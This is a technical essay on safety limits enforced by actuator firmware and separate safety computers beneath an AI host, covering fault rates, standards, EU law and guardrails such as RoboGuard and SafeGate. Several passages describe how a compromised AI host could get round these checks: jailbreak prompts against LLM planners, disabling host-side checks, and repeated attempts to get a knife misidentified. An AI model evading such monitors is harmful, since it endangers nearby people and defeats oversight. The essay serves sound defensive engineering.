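Tests that run every line can still miss numbers that are wrong for the car. Suppose a port treats a speed in miles per hour as kilometres per hour. The firmware would then calculate 62% of the car's true speed and allow 2.6 times the intended sideways acceleration. A unit test containing the same mistake would pass. A test in a vehicle, with speed and sideways acceleration measured independently, would expose the error.

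### The five types compared

| Question | Joint in torque control | Heater | Dosing pump | Pneumatic or tendon drive | Exchangeable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful quantity | Angle, speed, force | Temperature | Amount of substance | Force, sudden motion | Depends on the tool |
| Command or history | History: torque builds up speed | History: heat builds up | History: doses add up | History for air; present tension for tendons | Depends on the tool |
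| Controller's own measurement | Encoder, motor current | Temperature sensor, checked against heating rate | Flow, bottle weight, effect on the liquid | Cylinder pressure; tension and joint angle | Identity, weight |
| Time available | Milliseconds | Seconds to minutes | Minutes in the example | Milliseconds for motion | That of the fastest hazard |
| Left after power-off | Motion, height | Heat in the element | Siphoning, pressure in the tube | Trapped air, stretched cable | Spinning blade, hot tip |
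| Modes and who switches them | Position, speed, torque; firmware, at rest | Temperature or direct power; firmware | Single dose or continuous flow; firmware | Fill, hold, vent; pull or release; firmware | Set by the identity the controller reads |
| Before limits are installed | Brake closed, drive off | Heater off | Pump off, valve closed | Supply closed, load locked | Tool power off, default arm limits |

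## How far the controller itself can be trusted

The arm joint's firmware stores its 90-degree bound as 1.571 radians. Even without a bad command or an intruder, a stray particle or a dip in the supply voltage can flip one bit of that number and change the bound to, for example, 1.821 radians, or 104 degrees. The firmware still runs on time, so its watchdog does not trigger, and every check compares the joint's angle with the wrong bound.

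When the controller enforces the actuator limits, engineers have to show that the chip works, that its program is correct and that the program enforces the right limits, but they no longer have to prove anything about the AI.

### Hardware faults, programming errors and wrong requirements

According to Feng and colleagues, the functional-safety tradition aims to prevent harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. A systematic fault is part of the design, so every copy has it. Wrong requirements are also systematic faults, but their remedies differ from those for programming errors.

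| Fault | Example in the arm joint | Arms affected | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | A flipped bit changes the stored bound | One, at an unpredictable time | Better components, self-tests, a second channel |
| Programming error | A calculation overflows at high speed | All with the same firmware, whenever the input occurs | Code review, tests, proofs, a separately written check |
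| Wrong requirement | The braking value ignores the load in the gripper | All, in the situation the engineers overlooked | Hazard analysis, independent review, measurements on the real machine |

A second chip with the same firmware helps against a flipped bit but not against an overflow, because both chips make the same error at the same moment. Two separately written programs may avoid the overflow, but if they share a specification with the wrong braking value, both will use it. On the 737 MAX, MCAS repeated its commands as designed, so a more reliable computer would not have prevented them.

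A hostile host can rarely cause a hardware fault on demand, but it can search for an input that triggers a programming error and send that input to every arm with the same firmware. An average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often such an error will occur during an attack.

### Integrity levels as failure rates

Failure rates are useful for random hardware faults. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines performance levels (PL) from a to e. IEC 62061 defines safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3 for the same purpose. Both ratings depend partly on the rate of dangerous failures, those that stop the safety function from working.

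| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL | Chance in a year of 5,000 operating hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 0.005% to 0.05% |

The upper end of PL d is one dangerous failure per million hours. For an arm that operates 5,000 hours a year, that is a 0.5% chance of a dangerous failure each year, or about five failures a year among 1,000 arms. If the speed limit fails on an arm whose host is working normally, nothing may happen for months because the host seldom commands too much speed. A compromised host may do so immediately, which brings the accident rate closer to the failure rate.

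The dangerous failure rates of the parts in a safety chain add up. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens example of an emergency stop. The button and its wiring contribute 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, and two contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the power, 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ is good enough for PL e and amounts to about a 1 in 27,000 chance of a dangerous failure each year.

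Ding and colleagues built a similar chain around a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a light curtain, a safety controller and a wireless link. A walking robot would fall without power, so its own balancing program replaces the contactors and has to bring it to a standstill. That program has no established failure rate and runs on an ordinary computer without a safety rating. The chain's total failure rate therefore can't be calculated, and the researchers claim no safety rating for the complete system.

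The stop was tested by breaking the connection in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. But twelve successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Demonstrating PL d by testing alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years on one machine, so engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from component data instead.

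The missing rating also affects where the light curtain can go. Ding and colleagues put the longest response time at about 1.1 seconds, most of which the robot takes to stop. They appear to have assumed a wireless delay of 39 milliseconds, but the link's watchdog allows up to 192, which would bring the total to almost 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about two metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the 3-by-1.5-metre cell.

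### Why an ordinary microcontroller has no rating

A low failure rate is only part of a performance level. ISO 13849-1 also considers the following:

- the category, which describes the structure of the system, including whether it has a second channel;
- the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects;
- protection against common causes, which are events that disable both channels at once;
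- the way the manufacturer developed the software.

Even with correct code, an ordinary microcontroller has only one channel, so a single fault can remove the limit, which Category 3 does not allow. The chip may also have too few self-tests to find the fault, and its maker may not have published an analysis of how it fails.

Self-tests can find many faults. The firmware can store an inverted copy of the 90-degree bound and compare the two every cycle, which would reveal the flipped bit. It can also calculate a checksum of its program memory, compare its clock with a second one and read back the signal it sends to the motor. If a chip fails dangerously once per million hours and the tests catch 90% of those failures in time, the remaining dangerous failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. But a damaged processor may report that its tests have passed, or may be unable to switch off the motor when they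 fail, so something outside the processor has to be able to switch it off.

Suppose there are two channels, each with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and either can stop the motor. A test finds a failed channel within 24 hours. If the failures were independent, both channels would be out of action at a rate of about 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 24, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, which is about 40,000 times lower than the rate for one channel. But the channels may share a power supply or overheat together. For their IEC 62061 figures, Ding and colleagues assume that 10% of failures have a common cause. Here, common-cause failures alone would disable both channels at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the second channel makes the joint only about ten times safer.

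Industrial drives use the same structure for safe torque off. *Safety Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (2025) describes a Danfoss drive designed for SIL 3, with two identical channels and a diagnostic block that monitors both. If the block detects a fault, it opens the switches in the channels and cuts the power to the motor's output stage. Losing the supply voltage also turns the motor off.

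### The E-Gas concept

Cars have used a cheaper design since electronic accelerator pedals replaced the cable between the pedal and the engine. A working group of German car makers standardised it as E-Gas. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's summary of the specification, describes three levels:

1. Level 1 controls the engine. It also checks its own sensors and outputs.
2. Level 2 is a separate program that monitors level 1. For example, it can calculate how much torque the pedal position justifies and compare this with the torque the engine is producing.
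3. Level 3 checks that the processor still calculates correctly. A second, independent chip sends it questions and can shut off the actuator if an answer is wrong or late.

Texas Instruments suggests running levels 1 and 2 on two processing units of the same microcontroller, with an external device for level 3.

The questions detect more than a watchdog does, because a processor can refresh a watchdog on time and still calculate wrongly. For the arm joint, the second chip could send an angle of 1.071 radians and a speed of 4.2 rad/s, and request the distance left after a stop. The joint is 0.5 rad from the bound and needs 0.527 rad to stop in the worst case, so the correct answer is −0.027 rad. If a flipped bit has moved the bound to 1.821 radians, the controller returns +0.223 rad, and the second chip cuts the power. The controller has to calculate its answers with the same stored numbers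 and code as the real check, or the questions would not test that check.

The car also tests the shut-off path in each driving cycle (the time between starting and stopping the engine). Without this test, a switch that has stuck closed could go unnoticed until level 2 or level 3 needs it.

E-Gas depends on the engine being safe to stop. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) rates preventing unintended acceleration at ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four levels in ISO 26262. Missing acceleration has no safety rating, so the monitor may stop the engine if nothing milder works. An insulin pump or a drone could not use the same reaction. *EGAS Architecture Concept* also recommends the single-processor design only up to ASIL B and prefers two processors for the stricter levels.

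E-Gas makes the sender of a message responsible for its content, which does not suit a machine with an untrusted host. If another computer in the car requests torque, the engine controller checks that the message is recent and undamaged, but the sender has to make sure that the request is safe. On the arm, the sender is the host, so level 2 also has to check the content.

### Simple firmware

The arm's control loop fits on one page, and an engineer can read it in an afternoon. There is some truth in the argument that this simplicity makes the firmware safe and that ratings and second chips only add complexity. The E-Gas guidelines require simple monitoring functions, and Sha's Simplex architecture depends on a safety program small enough to verify.

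But short programs can still contain errors. Suppose the firmware stores the joint's speed in ten-thousandths of a radian per second and squares it to find the stopping distance. A signed 32-bit integer can hold values up to about 2.15 billion. At 4.5 rad/s, the square is 2.03 billion and the check works. At 5 rad/s, the square is 2.5 billion, which on most chips wraps around to about −1.8 billion. This makes the calculated stopping distance negative, so the check lets the joint keep moving. An engineer who tests only up to 4.5 rad/s will not see the error.

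Simplicity also doesn't protect against a flipped bit, and a simpler requirement can be less safe. The stopping-distance formula for constant speed is simpler than the one for a hostile host, but it allows speeds from which the joint cannot always stop. Some added complexity is therefore justified. E-Gas limits the resulting risk by keeping the complicated functions in level 1 and the monitors small.

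### Tests, proofs and injected faults

*opendbc* lists two checks on the panda's safety code beyond the unit tests and coding rules that apply to every openpilot car port. A general analysis tool searches the code for errors, and the compiler treats every warning as an error.

Even if the unit tests must run every line, they can miss mistakes, because a wrong line can still pass a test. Suppose the arm's check is one line that compares v²/(2b) with the distance left and omits the reaction time. A single test at 1 rad/s passes and gives 100% line coverage. A test at 4.2 rad/s with 0.5 rad left would reveal the mistake, because the line allows the movement when the joint should brake.

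Mutation testing can show that such a test is missing. A tool changes the code, for example by deleting the reaction time or replacing "less than" with "greater than", and then runs the tests. If they all still pass, they are too weak to detect the change. comma.ai's mutation test applies to its MISRA checks, and the documentation does not describe a similar one for the limits.

Testing every input is rarely practical. If the angle, speed and command each take up 16 bits, there are about 280 trillion combinations. Testing them all at a million per second would take about nine years and would still cover only one cycle at a time.

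Formal verification replaces these tests with a mathematical proof. For the arm, it would show that the actual firmware meets the one-cycle condition, so that no message can take the joint out of its safe set. It would also find the overflow if it modeled the chip's arithmetic rather than ideal whole numbers. Generating the code from the verified design, as Bak's industrial study of Simplex did, reduces the chance of mistakes in translating the design into code. Proofs are most practical for small monitors, which is another reason to keep level 2 small.

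A proof still depends on its assumptions. If it assumes the arm brakes at 20 rad/s² and a load halves that rate, the proof remains valid but no longer describes the arm. The compiler can also introduce errors after the proof, and a verified program cannot prevent a bit from flipping.

Engineers use fault injection to check the self-tests and monitors. They flip bits in memory, disconnect sensors, stop the clock or lower the supply voltage, and record whether the machine reaches its safe state in time. If they inject 300 random faults and the system detects them all, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of such faults. The conclusion applies to real faults only if the injected ones resemble them. Engineers who choose which faults to inject may also miss the ones that the designers of the self-tests missed.

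### A prototype with two boards

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a prototype built from inexpensive hardware and intended to meet Category 3 and PL d. It watches for people near a robot and stops it if someone comes too close. The prototype uses two identical boards with Rockchip RK3588 processors, which are far more powerful than a microcontroller. Each board runs its own neural network on camera images and produces its own stop signal. The boards exchange heartbeats, and each measures the other's supply voltages.

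During 10,000 cycles in three scenes, a board took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to turn an image into a decision. Huang and colleagues report a worst-case execution time of 57.7 milliseconds, but this is only the longest they observed in less than seven minutes of operation. Even if no cycle in 10,000 exceeds a limit, the true rate of late cycles could be as high as 0.03%, or about 30 an hour at this speed. The design orders an emergency stop when a cycle is late, so late cycles should mainly cause unnecessary stops.

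The researchers also injected four faults:

| Injected fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Neural processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 39.5 s |
| Heartbeat stops | 52 ms | 39.6 s |
| Sensor fails | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

The sensor's detection time is long because the software deliberately waits two seconds to avoid false alarms. A person can walk more than three metres in that time, so the other board has to detect them. The robot also depends on a single board during the 40 seconds a board takes to restart. Huang and colleagues assume that only one fault occurs at a time.

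The two boards run the same software, so if the neural network fails to recognise someone in unusual clothing, both boards may miss them. Huang and colleagues do not measure how often this happens for the protective stop. They also do not give the calculation of dangerous failures per hour that PL d requires, and they write that they do not claim full certification.

Their safety formula illustrates the danger of a wrong requirement. A language model helped them derive it from ISO 13849 during the design, but takes no part in the decisions while the robot runs. The robot may keep moving if the distance to the person is at least:

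relative speed × decision time + 1.5 × the robot's braking distance

Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s and needs half a second and 0.25 metres to stop, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The formula requires about 0.53 metres between them. But the person walks 0.8 metres while the robot brakes, so the robot is still moving at about 0.7 m/s when they meet. A safe distance would be about 1.2 metres. The formula's margin of 1.5 is only an example, and a larger one would solve the problem. A second board does not help, because it uses the same formula.

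### Tests that others can repeat

Manufacturers often test the limits in their devices in ways that outsiders cannot check. In *Proposal*, a thread on the Open Robotics forum, a developer suggests a common test for any device said to enforce limits between a host and its actuators. *Sentinel*, a Manifund funding page for the same project, describes a small microcontroller board that clamps commands before they reach the actuator. In the demonstration, the board keeps a servo between 10 and 170 degrees and records each requested and applied value.

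The test would send the board random and malformed messages and count how often it locks up. The results would go into an "evidence pack" with the configuration, the firmware version, the response times and a log that reveals later changes. Anyone with the same hardware could repeat the test. The developer describes the board as a bench prototype without a safety rating, and says the tests help prepare for certification but don't replace it.

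The project reports response times only up to the 99th percentile. In a loop that runs 1,000 times a second, this leaves out the slowest ten cycles per second on average. A limit has to hold in those cycles too, so the project should also report the longest measured response time and, if possible, a calculated upper bound.

A reply in the forum thread asks for harder tests. Its author writes that most of the failures they see are "a second door, not a weak door", meaning a second path to the actuator. The reply also asks how the limits behave under load, what happens when the supervisor (the part that enforces them) fails, and how often violations occur without any stress. Applied to the arm joint, the tests could look like this:

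| Test | Procedure | The joint passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Second path | Send motion commands through the drive's service port, the debug connector and every radio | It does not move, or the same limits apply |
| Load | Send 10,000 messages a second, half of them malformed, while the joint approaches 90 degrees | It stops before 90 degrees |
| Failure of the supervisor | Hold the controller in reset while the host requests motion | The drive stays off and the brake stays closed |
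| Baseline | Repeat the movements without any stress | It has no violations |

The baseline distinguishes a joint that exceeds its limit in 1% of normal movements from one that exceeds it only under load, which is a different problem. The supervisor test can also show that something other than the firmware was enforcing the limit. If the joint still stops at 90 degrees while the controller is in reset, another component is limiting it, and the earlier tests are not evidence that the firmware limit works.

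### Standards and EU law

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, generally required PL d with Category 3 for safety-related controls, unless a risk assessment justified another level. A single ordinary microcontroller would not have met that default, however good its code. The 2025 edition sets out requirements for individual safety functions in more detail and includes cybersecurity where it affects safety. According to Ding and colleagues, it still does not fit balancing humanoids, for the same reason that other robot standards don't.

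In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006. A note by the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that it applies from 20 January 2027, so the directive is still in force in October 2026. Annex III of the regulation contains several requirements that concern a controller with an AI host:

- Connecting another device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation.
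- Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must record interventions in that software.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where the risks call for it.
- A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.

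Fixed limits in the controller are a direct way to keep the arm in its movement space, because they still apply when the host's model changes. They are less effective at keeping the arm to its "defined task", since the controller cannot recognise what the arm is doing. The regulation also requires a third-party assessment for self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A manufacturer can probably avoid this assessment if the AI only plans movements and conventional firmware performs every safety function.

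The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, supports this division. Under its recitals, an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended only for automation or better performance does not count, even if it is part of a machine. Because this test depends on the provider's stated purpose, a machine could fall outside the rules for safety AI even if its safety in practice depends on the model. An engineer still has to show that the firmware's limits are sufficient without the model.

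The amendment also moves machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so that the requirements for high-risk AI in machines will come mainly from the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add these requirements to that regulation's Annex III, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment keeps the January 2027 date, although several industry associations had asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027 in CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026).

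## Harm that is possible within the limits

The arm can press a knife into someone's hand even if the joint's limits are correct, its controller works, and no message from the host can take the joint out of the safe set. The controller measures angles, motor currents and temperatures, none of which shows whether the gripper holds a sponge or a knife.

The last premise of the safety argument is that staying in the safe set prevents the harm in question. This holds when the harm depends only on quantities that the limits cover, such as joint angle or heater temperature, but not when it also depends on what the arm is holding, who is nearby or what a switch controls.

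### The same force, a thousand times the pressure

Suppose the firmware caps the force at the tip of the arm at 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag of flour. Spread over 1 cm², this force produces a pressure of 0.2 megapascals (MPa), like a firm push with a fingertip. The point of a knife may touch the skin over only 0.1 mm², which raises the pressure to 200 MPa, enough to pierce the skin. With a 0.5-metre link, the joint supplies 10 newton-metres in both cases, so the motor current is the same. A coded connector can identify a tool mounted on the arm, but not a knife that the gripper has picked up from a table.

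A slow, gentle movement can also be deadly. Suppose the arm closes the valve on a patient's oxygen supply. A quarter turn at 0.1 rad/s takes about 16 seconds and perhaps 2 newton-metres of torque. Every quantity the controller measures stays far inside its limits, and the injury happens minutes later in another room. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of switching off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance.

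Sinha and colleagues distinguish physical safety (staying out of a set of unsafe physical states) from semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and how people use them. A robot violates semantic safety if it leaves a blanket on a space heater or hands a one-year-old an uncut blueberry. They see no sharp boundary between the two, but semantic hazards depend more on context, and the harm tends to come longer after the action. The controller's safe set belongs to the physical end of this range.

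### Limits for the worst context

Engineers could try to choose limits that are safe in every context. Let z be everything about the situation that the controller cannot measure, and let S(z) be the set of states that are harmless in that situation. Such limits must confine the machine to states that belong to S(z) for every possible z. Each additional context can remove allowed states but cannot add any.

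A force limit low enough to prevent harm can be too low for ordinary tasks. To keep a knife's pressure down to 0.2 MPa, the firmware would have to cap the force at 0.02 N, the weight of two grams, and the arm could not lift an egg. A torque limit low enough to protect an oxygen valve would also prevent the arm from opening a jar. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says participants agreed that how much harm an action does depends on its context. A robot that spills water, for example, does less harm in a lab than in the home of someone who needs care. A limit that ignores context has to be set for the most harmful case, even when the robot is somewhere the same action would do less harm.

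Engineers can sometimes prevent a context-dependent harm with a geometric limit. If the arm and the valve are both bolted to the same wall, the firmware can block every combination of joint angles that brings the gripper near the valve. This does not work for a robot that moves around a home unless its controller can work out the robot's position without the host.

### Force limits for collaborative robots

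For industrial robot arms that share a workspace with people, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets maximum forces and pressures for each region of the body. Safety measures must either prevent a collision or keep its force and pressure below these values, according to *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021). The values come from pain thresholds, so a permitted collision should not cause an injury.

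*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The calculation treats the body part as a spring and assumes that it absorbs all the energy of the collision. If F is the permitted force and k the stiffness of the body part, the spring can absorb F²/(2k). Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives:

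v ≤ F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/(mass of the body part) + 1/(effective mass of the robot)

The robot's effective mass is the load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load has an effective mass of 11 kg. Suppose the permitted contact force F is 140 N, the contact stiffness k is 75 N/mm and a hand weighs 0.6 kg. The arm may then move at up to about 0.68 m/s if the hand is free to move away. If the arm can trap the hand against a table, the hand cannot recoil, the reduced mass μ rises to 11 kg, and the speed limit falls to about 0.15 m/s.

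A controller can enforce such a limit whatever the host sends, but doing so slows the robot's work. For a UR10e arm that might trap a hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) calculates a limit of 0.13 m/s from the specification. At this speed, a half-metre movement takes almost four seconds. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that most methods of this kind assume contact is always possible, so they slow the robot even when the nearest person is far away.

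The compromise also covers only blunt contact. When pressure is the binding limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, because force is pressure times area. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that a tool or a sharp object can reduce this area, and with it the safe force. If the 140 N in the example applies to a contact of 1 cm², the same formula gives 0.15 millimetres per second for a knife point of 0.1 mm², and moving half a metre would take almost an hour. This is a rough extrapolation, because the standards' thresholds apply to contacts of at least 1 cm².

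Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, began to collect the missing data. They dropped metal wedges, pointed corners and 1.5-millimetre sheets onto pig claws and chicken drumsticks as substitutes for the human hand. Across 468 tests, they recorded which combinations of mass, speed and shape marked the skin, cut it or damaged bone. An engineer can use these results to find a permitted speed for a screwdriver that is faster than the worst-case speed, but however good the data are, the controller needs a way to identify the object as a screwdriver. Animal tissue is an imperfect substitute, partly because processing had toughened the pigs' skin, and Kirschner and colleagues call for tests on human samples.

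### What 0.9 seconds gives the driver

openpilot handles context by leaving it to a person. Its lateral limits, which comma.ai's *Safety* documentation takes from two standards for driver assistance, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, let the car move at most one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. This corresponds to a constant sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s².

Drifting one metre off course can be harmless or fatal, depending on what is in the next lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so a hostile host could push it over the line in just over 0.8 seconds. The panda enforces the same limits whether the next lane is empty or contains a motorcyclist. Only the driver can see whether the lane is occupied and brake in time. If the driver took two seconds to react, the car would already be almost five metres off course, more than a full lane.

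The limit therefore gives an attentive driver time to act, but does not prevent a collision by itself. comma.ai describes driver alertness as "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use. If nobody is watching a household robot, the time its limits provide goes unused.

### The case for layered safety

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that limits at the end of the chain are not enough for robots controlled by AI. Their paper, *Beyond alignment*, calls for layered guardrails that take context into account. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), co-author Hamed Hassani says that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". Robey explains that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough for earlier robots, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. The researchers propose explicit rules for the AI, checks at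 several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information.

The main example of harm within the limits is hot water, which a robot may pour into a mug but not onto a hand. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, writes that the tilt, flow rate and path can be identical in both cases. When they are, no limit on those quantities can block one pour and allow the other.

*Open questions in physical AI safety* claims that current work "guards the wrong layer" because it prevents bumps, which the paper considers a solved problem, while nothing guards the model's decisions. Limits on motion do leave those decisions unguarded, but preventing bumps is not a solved problem, since engineers still cannot guarantee that a walking humanoid will stop without falling.

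Proponents of layered safety also want to keep the last layer. Barez, who co-wrote *Beyond alignment*, asks for safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Rules given to the model are a weak substitute. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every language model in one study approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

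### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) built RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, to check a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. An engineer gives RoboGuard general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a description of the robot's possible actions. While the robot works, it uses its sensors to build a map of objects and places. A second language model, kept separate from the user's prompt, reads the rules and the map and writes constraints in temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. If the map contains a doorway, for example, a constraint may require the robot to leave the doorway after entering it. A conventional program then compares the plan with the constraints and overrides the plan if they conflict.

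Firmware cannot detect the harm a robot does by blocking a doorway. A robot standing still in front of an emergency exit is in the controller's usual safe state, even if people need to get out.

The RoboGuard tests covered seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an exit and knocking a shelf onto someone, each worded in ten ways and tried in three simulated environments. Against prompts from the RoboPAIR attack, RoboGuard reduced the share of attempts that led to unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%. An attacker with access to RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2% of attempts. RoboGuard let all the safe tasks through. On a real wheeled robot it stopped all 35 attacks, though with so few trials the true failure rate could still be as high as 8% (at 95% confidence).

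RoboGuard's main weakness is its reliance on a map. In one trial, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid until the sensors detected someone, and then it blocked the plan. It would not have protected a person the sensors missed. Ravichandran and colleagues also note that temporal logic may be unsuitable where continuous motion is critical to safety. Firmware limits are much better suited to those cases.

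### SafeGate

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, present SafeGate, which can also ask a person for missing information. It processes a command in six stages:

1. A language model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. It considers the task alone, then the surroundings, and then the person whom the robot is serving. It also lists what it doesn't know.
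2. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template that people have written, with conditions for preventing it.
3. Fixed rules authorise the command, reject it or defer it to a person. A severe hazard that nothing can prevent leads to rejection, and a critical unknown leads to a question.
4. If SafeGate authorises the command, it compiles the conditions into a contract for the task.
5. A program checks the robot's plan against the contract.
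6. A monitor checks the contract again before and after each action, and halts the robot if it finds a violation.

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written tasks and compared them with RoboGuard and with two language models that made the decision on their own.

| System | Safe tasks accepted | Unsafe tasks accepted | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
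| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | cannot defer |

RoboGuard's 39% and the 2.3% from its own test measure different things. Its own test used attacks meant to produce openly harmful behaviour. Many of SafeGate's tasks look innocent, such as taking a bottle with unspecified contents from the fridge to someone in the bedroom. In 30 simulated scenarios, the danger came from a combination of harmless elements, from missing information or from what the robot left behind. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard allowed 28. Firmware would have allowed any that stayed within its limits, because carrying a bottle of bleach takes the same motor currents as carrying a bottle of water.

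SafeGate's designers produced these results on a benchmark they also created. The test contained 100 unsafe tasks, so even if SafeGate accepted none of them, its true rate of accepting unsafe tasks could still be about 3%. SafeGate deferred only 28.3% of the ambiguous tasks, and Obi and colleagues write that its deferral needs further work. They describe their experiments on a real robot only qualitatively and report no tests with jailbreaks. SafeGate's language model processes the user's command directly, so an attacker could try to word a command so that the model fails to list a hazard. The fixed rules can act only on hazards and unknowns that the model lists.

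### Contextual checks on the host

A contextual check that runs on the host can be compromised along with it. RoboGuard was designed to withstand hostile prompts, and its results are evidence that it often does. But an intruder with administrator rights on the host can switch the check off, delete a person from its map or send commands straight to the controller. The firmware still enforces its limits, but the robot loses its protection against contextual harm.

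Ravichandran and colleagues guarantee that RoboGuard's second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever plan the robot's AI proposes. But this guarantee assumes that RoboGuard itself is intact and that its language model has written the right constraints. In a test where attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the rate to 12.8%. Replacing that model could also change the results, so an engineer would have to repeat the tests. The controller's limits don't need to be retested when the AI changes.

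### Sensors on a separate safety computer

A separate safety computer could restore some of this independence. It would have its own camera and other sensors and its own connection to the controller, and the host would be unable to change its software. The host would send it plans to check, and the controller would accept looser limits only from the safety computer.

The simplest version needs no AI. In tests with the UR10e, a touch-sensitive skin connected to the emergency stop allowed the robot to move at 0.45 m/s, compared with 0.13 m/s under the specification's calculation. Part of the gain may come from measuring the forces instead of calculating them, but the skin also detected contact that the robot could not have measured at its joints in time. Similarly, a laser scanner can detect when nobody is near, so the force limits are unnecessary.

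Recognising a knife or a wet floor takes a trained model. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a model can set limits for a conventional controller. In its system, CORE, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, identifies dangerous areas in the camera image, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. CORE marks these areas on a map, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of them. In experiments, CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods without contextual reasoning. But its guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the model detects a dangerous area before the robot enters it.

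On the arm, the safety computer could use a camera in the gripper to identify the object, and the controller would keep force and speed low for anything sharp or unknown. Unknown objects need this default because the host still decides where the camera goes and could cover it or turn off the lights. The host can also try repeatedly. If the model mistakes one knife in 1,000 for something harmless and each attempt is independent, a host that picks up the knife every ten seconds has about an even chance of getting it misidentified within 700 attempts, or just under two hours. After a few rejected objects, the controller should stop the arm until someone has checked it.

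With this arrangement, safety depends on the error rate of the model in the safety computer rather than on the host. That computer also needs much more code than the controller, which makes it harder to certify. Its sensors will still miss some relevant facts. Sinha and colleagues observe that a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk. Similarly, a camera that recognises a valve cannot show that a patient in the next room depends on it.

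### Dividing the work

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* separates action safety (whether a movement respects physical constraints), decision safety (whether it is appropriate in context) and human-centred safety (whether it fits people's intentions and norms). Firmware can handle most of action safety. It is the right place to prevent a harm if engineers can express that harm as a bound on something the controller measures itself, and if the machine can still do its job when the bound applies in every situation. Contextual checks suit harms that a camera, a map or the wording of a command can reveal. People have to decide when the relevant facts are not in the robot's data, or when an error would be severe and irreversible.

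| Harm | Main protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The joint passes 90 degrees; the heater gets too hot; the pump exceeds its total | Firmware | Wrong limits or a faulty controller |
| The arm hits someone with a blunt surface | Firmware, with force and speed limits | The load or contact area differs from the assumed worst case |
| The arm cuts someone with an object it has picked up | A contextual check on a separate computer, which sets the firmware's limits | The check mistakes a knife for something harmless |
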